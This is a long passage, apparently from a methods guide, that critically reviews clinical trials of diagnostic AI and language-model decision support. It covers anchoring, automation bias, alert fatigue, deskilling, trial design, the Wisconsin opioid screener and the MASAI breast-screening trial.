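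The share of notes with all six current grades right rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, a difference of about 11 notes in 170. Both percentages are low because one wrong grade fails the note. Without help, staff got 76.3% of individual grades right, which would give all six right in 20% of notes (0.763⁶) if errors were independent. With help they got 80.9% right, but the confidence interval for this improvement ran from 1.4 percentage points worse to 10.1 points better, so the evidence of better grading is weak. The improvement was clearer for attributing events to the drug, where accuracy on current events rose from 84.1% to 93.3%.

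Agreement between staff rose much more than accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. For current grades, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of ten notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other.

Agreement like this can come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If ten reviewers all copy software that is right 80% of the time, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong on one label in five. Ten equally accurate reviewers working independently will agree less, but a majority vote among them could correct many of the errors. Grading accuracy in the trial rose by under 5 points while agreement rose sharply, as one would expect if staff had largely replaced their own varied mistakes with the system's. In the earlier live observation, the two coordinators also agreed more closely with the system's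 grades (average kappa 0.89) than with each other's (0.80).

The researchers think anchoring probably explains the convergence, but say their trial was not designed to distinguish better consistency from uncritical acceptance. One way to distinguish them is to compare assisted and unassisted staff on only the labels the system got wrong. If unassisted staff got half of those right and assisted staff got a fifth, the system would be misleading people who could have done better alone. This comparison is possible because every note had both assisted and unassisted readers, though 20 notes may contain too few system errors for a precise answer.

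The notes came from the archive, where the system had done well. In the silent trial, its grades matched the human reviewer's in only 62% of notes. Staff using it on live notes would have more errors to catch and might save less time.

### Trials of language models on written cases

Giving doctors a strong model does not guarantee better diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 American physicians to work through written cases with either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with a confidence interval for the difference from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

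The researchers suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they tested none of these explanations. The model's score when working alone also came from cases that a person had already written up. Ling's experiment with GPT-5.5 suggests how much easier it is to diagnose from a write-up than to decide what to ask and examine.

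Another trial found a benefit when physicians were choosing what to do next. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians on five management cases by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. A clinic with 15-minute appointments would have to decide whether a somewhat better plan was worth that time.

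In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. A trial that recruits trainees may therefore overestimate the benefit to a specialist clinic.

### Trials in working clinics

The largest live trial considered here of a language model's effect on diagnosis took place in 16 clinics around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who train for three years and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read what they typed into the record and, without being asked, displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore.

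Experienced family doctors then reviewed the records of 2,000 of the 9,691 consultations. They rated diagnoses more highly in the group with the software (odds ratio 1.74, confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). If 80% of diagnoses in the comparison group reached a given rating, this ratio would mean about 87% did in the software group. Ratings of treatment plans improved by a similar amount, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

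Those ratings depend on what the clinical officers wrote, and the software let them copy its suggestions into the note. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect changes in the notes rather than in the clinicians' thinking. The researchers also counted specific diagnoses, and these did not increase. The odds ratio for a new diagnosis of high blood pressure was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08), and for malnutrition in children it was 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64). Clinical officers with the software identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes, which the researchers suggest may be because the model had recognised some of them as already diabetic. Neither correct antibiotic use nor treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main outcome, differed detectably.

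*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of software that analyses heart sounds and a 15-second electrical trace of the heartbeat, both recorded by a digital stethoscope. The trial randomised 205 general practices with about 1.5 million patients. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the device did not detectably increase diagnoses.

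Clinicians seldom used the AI stethoscope. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations in a year, or about 13 each. Even if every examination was of a different person, the device reached fewer than 2% of the practices' 701,933 patients. If those patients had the same risk as everyone else, doubling their diagnosis rate would have raised total diagnoses by less than 2%, which the trial could not have detected. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of the researchers as saying that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not connect well to the record system.

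Patients examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to receive a new heart failure diagnosis as those who were not. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because doctors are more likely to use a stethoscope on breathless patients. The randomised comparison avoids this problem by counting every patient in the practice, whether or not a doctor used the device on them.

The result can differ when a trial makes the examination routine. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a Nigerian trial of about 1,200 women that compared usual care with screening, by a similar stethoscope and an electrocardiogram, for a pregnancy-related weakness of the heart. The trial found the weakness in 4.1% of the screened group and 2.0% of the usual-care group. The odds ratio for the stethoscope was 2.12, but *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular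 care* gives a confidence interval from 1.05 to 4.27, so the true benefit could be small.

### Over-reliance on wrong answers

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting software's wrong answer when one would not have given that answer alone. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit of accepting right answers depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose a doctor is right in 750 of 1,000 cases, makes mistakes unrelated to the software's, and switches to the software's answer in 40% of the cases where the two disagree. If the software is right 90% of the time, the doctor corrects 90 mistakes (40% of 225) and makes 30 new ones (40% of 75), for a net gain of 60 correct answers. If it is right 70% of the time, the doctor corrects 70 mistakes and makes 90 new ones, for a net loss of 20.

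Clinicians who can tell good advice from bad will follow correct advice more often than wrong advice. A study therefore needs to measure the two rates separately, because a single acceptance rate combines them.

Researchers can plant errors in a model's advice to measure how clinicians respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases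 with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with unreliable advice do worse than doctors with none. Half of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. A doctor who notices several errors in an hour may become suspicious of the rest, so doctors could be less watchful in practice, where errors are rarer.

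Some evidence suggests the opposite problem, that clinicians disregard sound advice. In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel examined 1,000 consultations with a red alert and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918. Clinical officers followed it fully in only 195 and partly in 573. The panel considered the officers' decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Panel members had seen the advice and may have anchored on it, but the officers were plainly not accepting everything. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also describes a well-documented tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate.

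Doctors can ignore good advice on one patient and follow bad advice on the next. A hospital that responds to over-reliance by telling doctors to be sceptical may reduce the second mistake but increase the first. A cue that differs between good and bad advice would help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

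The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show whether the traffic light caused the effect. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than the mistakes a model makes by itself, because different models may make the same mistakes. A hospital should test such a cue on real errors from its silent trial.

Explanations are a less certain safeguard. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation that fits a doctor's intuition can make the doctor more confident whether or not the prediction is right.

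### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after receiving too many, especially false ones. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic sepsis model's predictions hour by hour, they found 24 false flags for each true one, so a nurse who dismissed every flag would have been right 96% of the time.

A high dismissal rate does not prove fatigue, because dismissing a false alarm is the correct response. Suppose a ward receives 100 correct alerts and 300 false ones each month:

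| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that staff acted on | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| False alerts that staff acted on | 60 of 300 | 10 of 300 |
| All alerts dismissed | 70% | 89% |

The staff have become better at recognising false alarms, but they also miss 25 more real cases a month. The overall dismissal rate does not separate these changes, so the ward would need to check a sample of dismissed alerts against the reference standard and compare each person's early and late responses. Randomly assigning some wards a higher threshold would test whether staff respond better when they receive fewer alerts.

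The trials described here give only indirect evidence of what clinicians do with the output. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing, and the researchers note that false markings on the screen could be exhausting. Falling use of the British stethoscope looks similar, but that device required an extra step from doctors and did not interrupt them.

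The Kenyan clinical officers seldom followed red alerts fully, even though more than nine in ten of those reviewed were appropriate, which suggests that false alarms are not the only reason people ignore alerts. The officers might have disagreed, lacked a drug or test, or stopped paying attention after many yellow signals, and the response counts don't show which. Having staff choose from a short list of reasons when they dismiss an alert would help separate these explanations, though busy staff tend to pick whichever reason is quickest.

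Alerts can also work well. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a 43,234-patient trial of software that read electrocardiograms and alerted staff to a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. In the emergency department, the median time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them. Staff who receive this alert have a clear and urgent next step, whereas an alert for possible sepsis gives them much less to act on if the patient is already on antibiotics.

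Saleem and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of decision-support software in emergency departments and found that adoption depended more consistently on connection to the record system, fit with the workflow and clinicians' involvement than on accuracy alone. Only 8 of the 20 studies that evaluated such systems included a live or prospective test.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software may become worse at the task without it, which would matter when the software fails or performs poorly on a particular patient. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor withdraws the camera.

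Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study of 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced the software. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

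The study was observational, so other changes could explain the result. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the extra workload could have lowered detection. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect detection. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but that difference would have raised detection rather than lowered it.

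Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

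Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but three of the seven doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), so there was no sign of lasting learning or loss. For the experienced group it was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

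That interval does not rule out the Polish finding. An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower a starting rate of 28.3% to about 23%. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order over many months, so the experience they gained could have offset a loss of skill, especially in trainees.

The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors work unaided again. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that plans to keep using its software.

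Loss of skill would also distort trials of the software. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a trial. During the trial, they still find them in 28% of patients with the software but in only 22% without it, because they have come to depend on it. The trial would report a 6-point benefit, although patients would be no better off than before. Zhou reports that the Polish researchers raised this possibility about earlier colonoscopy trials, but considers it hard to support without examining how each trial was run. To check for it, a hospital can measure unassisted performance before anyone sees the software, then again on randomly chosen cases with the output hidden. It could also keep a group of clinicians who never use the software.

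### What DECIDE-AI asks for

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first, small-scale studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how people work with the system) and preparation for a larger trial. Its developers consulted 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups.

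*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Under the checklist, researchers should identify the study in its title as an early clinical evaluation and name the problem the system addresses. They should describe the condition, current practice, the intended patients and users, how the system will fit into care and its possible effects, including those on patients. Suggested contents for the abstract include the type of algorithm, the main safety measures and the human factors studied.

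Guidelines other than DECIDE-AI cover the planning and reporting of larger trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers a trial's protocol, including how the system will receive its inputs and deliver its outputs. CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including the skills users need and an analysis of the system's errors. The review recommends that researchers document from the start how clinicians review, override or act on the output, instead of waiting until the software has proved accurate.

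DECIDE-AI also recommends reporting the number of users as well as patients. A pilot at the diabetes clinic might include 4,000 patients but only 12 doctors, and if two of those doctors ordered most of the extra blood tests, the result would reflect their habits more than how another 12 doctors would respond.

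## Measuring what happens to patients

Clinicians can respond to a classifier as its developers hoped without their patients becoming healthier, perhaps because the treatment works poorly or because the patients would have received it anyway. To learn whether the classifier helps, a hospital needs an impact study that compares patients' health with and without it. Such studies are difficult because few patients could benefit from the classifier.

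### From a correct flag to a prevented event

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a condition and a classifier flags 16 of them, as in the imaginary diabetes clinic. Each of the 20 will have one serious event, such as an emergency admission, unless treatment prevents it. Clinicians act on 22% of the flags, and treatment prevents the event in one of every five patients treated.

| Step | Patients per 1,000 |
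|---|---|
| Have the condition | 20 |
| Receive a flag | 16 |
| Have a clinician who acts on the flag | 3.5 |
| Avoid an event | 0.7 |

The software therefore prevents about 0.7 of the 20 events (16 × 0.22 × 0.2). Increasing its sensitivity from 80% to 95% would raise that to 0.84, while persuading clinicians to act on 60% of flags would raise it to 1.9. The 0.7 estimate is optimistic because clinicians would have treated some of the 3.5 patients without a flag. If they would have treated half of them, the software prevents only 0.35 events.

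A study has to detect this small effect among all the events that the software can't influence. If 140 of every 1,000 patients have an event without the software, about 139.3 would have one with it. A trial that randomised all patients would need about 7.7 million of them for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Researchers can shrink the trial by randomising only the patients the classifier flags and hiding the alert for half of them. This leaves out the patients whose care the software doesn't change. With 40 false alarms per 1,000 patients, the trial would still need about 47,000 flagged patients, and researchers would have to screen about 830,000 people to find them. Few teams can run a study of that size, so most measure something that happens before the patient's final outcome.

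### What to measure

An endpoint is an outcome by which researchers judge an intervention. An impact study may need several kinds.

| Kind of endpoint | Examples |
|---|---|
| Process of care | Specialist consultations, minutes until antibiotics |
| Health | Deaths, readmissions, days alive and out of hospital |
| Harm from false alarms | Unnecessary biopsies, drug side effects, a wrong label in the record |
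| Overdiagnosis | Extra cases that would never have made the patient ill |
| Cost | Software, staff time and treatment, minus any care avoided |
| Differences between groups | Any of the above by sex, ethnicity or language |

Overdiagnosis is hard to measure because nobody can tell which patients it affects. A doctor who removes a tiny cancer will never learn whether it would have grown, so researchers have to compare groups over time. For example, screening with software might find 60 cancers per 10,000 people while ordinary screening finds 50. If the ordinary screening group catches up as its missed cancers cause symptoms, the software only found the extra cancers earlier. If the gap remains after many years, the extra cases were probably overdiagnosed.

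A classifier that helps patients on average may still widen the gap in outcomes between groups, for example if it performs worse on the notes of people who speak through an interpreter. To find out, the team has to compare the benefit between groups directly, and a trial just large enough to detect an average benefit will usually be too small for that comparison.

### When an earlier endpoint can stand in for a later one

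A surrogate is an earlier endpoint that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Using one is reasonable if good trials have already shown that improving it improves health in patients like those the classifier finds. The time taken to reopen a blocked artery after a heart attack is a fairly strong surrogate, because the patient clearly has the disease and more heart muscle dies the longer treatment is delayed.

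A new diagnosis is a weak surrogate for patients' health outcomes, because software may find milder cases that gain less from treatment than the patients in earlier trials, whom doctors had usually diagnosed in the ordinary way. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* downgrades the evidence on heart failure detection partly because a diagnosis is only a surrogate.

The surrogate also has to capture harms. A sepsis alert that speeds up antibiotics will look successful if judged by time to treatment, even if many of the extra doses go to patients without an infection. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that measured both time to treatment and recovery. It randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with an alert that also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the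 alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The trial ran at a single centre, so the result may depend on that centre's pharmacy team.

### Comparing patients before and after

The cheapest study design compares patients treated before the hospital introduced the software with patients treated after. Other changes over the same period, such as new staff, new drugs or a milder flu season, can also produce a difference. Hospitals also tend to buy software after a bad year, and the next year would often have been better without it.

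Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing the same months of each year, using several earlier years to estimate the existing trend, and including a similar hospital that didn't adopt the software. They can also track an outcome the software should not affect, such as deaths from an unrelated illness. If those deaths fell as much as deaths from sepsis, a general improvement is the likelier explanation.

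### Introducing the software ward by ward

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the software and the wards adopt it one after another in a random order. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the software. Its main weakness is that data from wards without the software come mostly from earlier months. If the rate of a complication is falling across the hospital for unrelated reasons, software that does nothing can appear to reduce it unless the analysis adjusts for the trend.

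| Month | Complication rate in every ward | Wards without software | Wards with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 14% | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 12% | 0 | 4 |

If the wards are the same size, the average complication rate is 18% without the software and 14% with it, so software that has no effect appears to prevent more than a fifth of complications. Comparing wards within the same month removes this error. Staff who move between wards can still carry new habits, and the software's effect may change as people get used to the alerts.

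*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* includes two stepped-wedge trials. In one, software read brain scans and notified the stroke team by phone, and patients reached clot removal 11.2 minutes sooner. In the other, software searched records for people with an irregular heartbeat who might need a blood thinner, but prescriptions did not detectably increase.

When hospitals adopt a system in stages and the order isn't random, keener or better-staffed hospitals may go first. Taj and colleagues describe a non-random staggered introduction in 19 American hospitals, where nurses at a remote centre reviewed hourly risk scores for ward patients. Among patients whose scores triggered an alert, or would have done so had the system been running, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where it was running (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Comparison with hospitals still waiting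 for the system makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, but it can't remove every difference between early and late adopters.

### Randomising clinics or patients

Randomising whole clinics rather than individual patients keeps doctors from mixing two ways of working, but it multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Here m is the number of patients per clinic, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. With 500 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many patients. A trial with few clinics may also have unbalanced groups by chance. Staff who know their clinic's group before enrolling patients may choose different kinds of patients, so including everyone registered at the clinic is safer.

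Randomising individual patients requires the fewest people and usually gives the best-balanced groups. But doctors who learn from the alerts will start to spot similar cases in the control group without them, which makes the software look less useful than it is.

Whichever design they choose, researchers should use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were assigned, including patients whose doctors ignored the software. Comparing only patients whose doctors responded can be badly misleading. Taj and colleagues describe a five-hospital study that compared patients whose clinicians confirmed a sepsis alert with patients whose clinicians did not. Mortality was lower in the first group, but clinicians may be quicker to confirm an alert when the diagnosis is clear, or when the ward is calm and care is better in other ways. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences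 between the groups, but not for how busy the ward was if nobody recorded it.

### The Wisconsin opioid screener

The opioid classifier described earlier went into use at the University of Wisconsin's hospital on 1 March 2023. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) compared the eight months from then to 31 October with the same months of 2021 and 2022. The journal version, *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (2025), gives the same odds ratios in its supplement.

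The study covered 51,760 hospitalisations, about a third of them after the launch. Throughout the study, doctors could request an addiction consultation whenever they thought a patient needed one. After the launch, an alert recommending one also appeared each time a clinician opened a flagged patient's chart. The consultation team could offer counselling, medication for opioid use disorder and referral to treatment outside the hospital.

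| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations with an addiction consultation | 460 (1.35%) | 267 (1.51%) |
| Hospitalisations with medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% |
| Median hours until the consultation order | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Readmission within 30 days, consulted patients | 63 (13.7%) | 21 (7.9%) |
| Readmission within 30 days, all patients | 13.9% | 14.0% |

One passage of the preprint gives 385 consultations instead of 727. The rates in the table fit only 727, and 385 is the number of consulted patients who received medication.

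The odds of a consultation were 1.09 times as high after the launch (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.28), so the screener did not detectably change them. Afshar and colleagues call this a success because they had planned a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the new arrangement is worse by more than a set margin. They set the margin at 0.5 percentage points when they expected about 3% of inpatients to misuse opioids. The actual starting rate was 1.35%, so consultations could have fallen by more than a third and the new arrangement would still have counted as non-inferior.

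The result also doesn't show that the software can replace doctors' judgement, because doctors still ordered 233 of the 267 consultations without using the alert. Those 233 alone amount to about 1.32% of hospitalisations, almost the same as the earlier rate.

### What happened to the alerts

The system issued 4,328 alerts during 157 hospitalisations, with a median of 10 per stay. Clinicians ordered a consultation through the alert in 34 of the 157 (21.7%). Of 3,789 dismissals, 90.6% had no documented reason. Clinicians marked only 102 alerts as inappropriate, which Afshar and colleagues take as a sign that most dismissals had little to do with the model's accuracy. But clinicians could have had any reason for dismissing an alert without explanation, including that the patient wasn't misusing opioids.

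The classifier flagged about 9 stays in every 1,000, although the team had expected 26 from tests on archived records. Only 157 stays triggered an alert, so at least 110 of the 267 patients who had a consultation never triggered one. The classifier may have missed them, or a doctor may have ordered the consultation before the score passed the threshold. Running the classifier afterwards on complete notes for all 267 patients would help distinguish these explanations.

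Consultations increased, but so did the share of consulted patients who received no medication for opioid use disorder, from 43.5% to 53.2%. Some of these patients may have benefited from counselling or referral, but a team that used consultations as a surrogate for drug treatment would have wrongly concluded that treatment had increased.

Black patients made up 11.5% of those consulted before the launch and 16.5% afterwards. They made up about 6% of the hospital's patients in both periods. The change could easily be due to chance. If it were real, it could mean better access to care or more suspicion of Black patients, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

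### Testing the readmission claim

Among consulted patients, the odds of readmission within 30 days after the launch were 0.53 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.91). Afshar and colleagues calculate that this equals 15.6 fewer readmissions (2.1 to 27.1) and conclude that the screener was a factor in the decrease.

The alerts appear to have reached too few people to explain all 16 avoided readmissions. At the earlier rate of 13.7%, the 34 patients with a consultation ordered through an alert would have had about five readmissions. Even if the consultations had prevented all five, about 11 would need another explanation.

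The alerts may have had effects that this count misses. A doctor could dismiss an alert, speak to the patient, and order the consultation later from the ordinary menu. But even if alerts prompted a consultation for all 157 flagged patients, those consultations would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of the roughly 22 readmissions expected at the earlier rate. Flagged patients may have been at higher risk than this, but the effect would still need to be very large.

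A change in who received consultations could account for some of the fall. After the launch, 22.5% of consulted patients had a diagnosis of alcohol misuse, down from 32.0%, and 5.2% had liver disease, down from 10.7%. Afshar and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, insurance and an overall score for other illnesses, but patients could also have differed in other ways, such as whether they had somewhere to live. In addition, the earlier periods were during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the illicit drug supply was changing throughout.

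Among all hospitalised adults, the odds ratio for readmission was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07). This result doesn't disprove the claim either, because preventing 16 readmissions in about 17,700 hospitalisations would lower the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, far too little for this study to detect.

The team could have made a better comparison by running the classifier on the 2021 and 2022 notes, finding the patients it would have flagged, and comparing their readmissions with those of the patients it flagged in 2023. Neither group would then depend on whether a doctor chose to order a consultation. The trial protocol suggests this approach in one passage, which defines the main outcome as consultations among patients who screened positive "or would have screened positive", although another passage refers to all hospitalised adults. A stronger design would hide the alert for a random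 half of flagged patients.

### What the screener cost

Running the screener for eight months cost $106,100 more than usual care, mostly for an engineer. That is $6,801 for each of the estimated 15.6 readmissions avoided, compared with an average cost of $16,300 for a readmission. If the alerts prevented only the five or so readmissions expected among the 34 patients, the cost would be about $23,000 each. Neither figure includes the $355,700 the hospital spent on building the system and training staff.

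The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* describes $108,800 in savings, but that sum is 16 times $6,801, so it is what the hospital spent to avoid the readmissions. The article also reports that readmissions fell from about 14% to 8% among hospitalised adults in general, when the fall applies only to those who had a consultation. The American Hospital Association's *Study finds AI screening for OUD led to fewer hospital readmissions* says the lower odds of readmission applied to patients "screened by AI", but that group included every adult in the hospital, and its readmission rate did not change.

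### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. Researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

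Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In this table, the numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated from the sensitivities.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
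| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate. The confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Its upper end was just below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The stronger argument for the software is that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44% while interval cancers stayed within the agreed margin.

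The top two rows of the table also raise the question of overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The other 65 or so would either have come to light later or never have caused illness. The next screening round could help to tell these apart. If it finds about 65 more cancers in the standard group than in the AI group, the software mostly brought diagnoses forward, which may still help because smaller cancers are easier to treat. Until then, the higher sensitivity is hard to interpret, because detecting cancers that would never have caused illness also raises it.

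MASAI gives much better evidence of an effect on patients than the opioid study. Its two groups differed at the start only by chance. Its main outcome was interval cancer, which happens to the patients themselves, and the researchers counted it in nearly everyone randomised. Interval cancers are still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, and comparing deaths would take a longer and larger trial.

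The MASAI result applies to software that decides how many radiologists read an image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two studies that used AI differently. In one trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was only 4% higher than without AI. In a Korean study, a single radiologist used AI, and detection was 13.8% higher. The review calculates an average for the three studies but advises against using it because they addressed different questions.

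### A large trial that found no effect

The British stethoscope trial produced the same two kinds of result as the opioid study, a favourable one among patients examined with the device and a null one across whole practices. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the null result came from the intention-to-treat analysis, which compared all registered patients at 96 practices with the stethoscope and 109 without it.

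Some coverage gave more prominence to the result that favoured the device. The Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* opens by saying that the device detects heart conditions "faster and more frequently", and only later reports that total heart failure diagnoses did not rise significantly. A hospital reading such an account should look for the result that includes every patient in each randomised group.

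### What reviews of randomised trials have found

Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. In 70 of them (81%), the main endpoint favoured the AI. But in 46 trials the main endpoint was a measure of diagnostic performance, such as the number of polyps a doctor found, and 54 trials took place at a single centre. The median trial had 359 patients. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 trials, and four groups ran 24 of those. Han and colleagues consider publication bias likely, meaning that disappointing trials may have gone unpublished.

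AI did not reliably save time. Time fell significantly in 18 of the 52 trials that measured it and rose significantly in 13. AI saved time in all five radiology trials, but colonoscopies took longer with it in many of the colonoscopy trials, perhaps because doctors who find more polyps have more to remove.

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* searched for trials up to April 2026 and found 31 randomised trials, 22 of which reported a significant benefit on their main endpoint. The trials had about 1.7 million patients in total, but 92% of them were in the stethoscope trial, and the median trial had only 455. Seven of the 31 trials had a low risk of bias.

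Only three trials used what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint as their main outcome, and all three favoured the AI:

| Trial | Outcome | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram software, 15,965 hospital patients, Taiwan | Death within 90 days | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Stroke decision support, 21,603 patients, China | New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
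| Software guiding a heart procedure, 357 patients, five countries | Return of an irregular heartbeat within a year | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.57) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate in the AI group. The first trial is the closest to a test of a diagnostic classifier, though its interval almost reaches 1. The stroke software is a broader decision-support system, and the third program showed doctors where to treat the heart. When the reviewers pooled three trials of image-based decision support, serious cardiovascular events were 26% less frequent with AI, but the result was no longer statistically significant if they removed any one trial.

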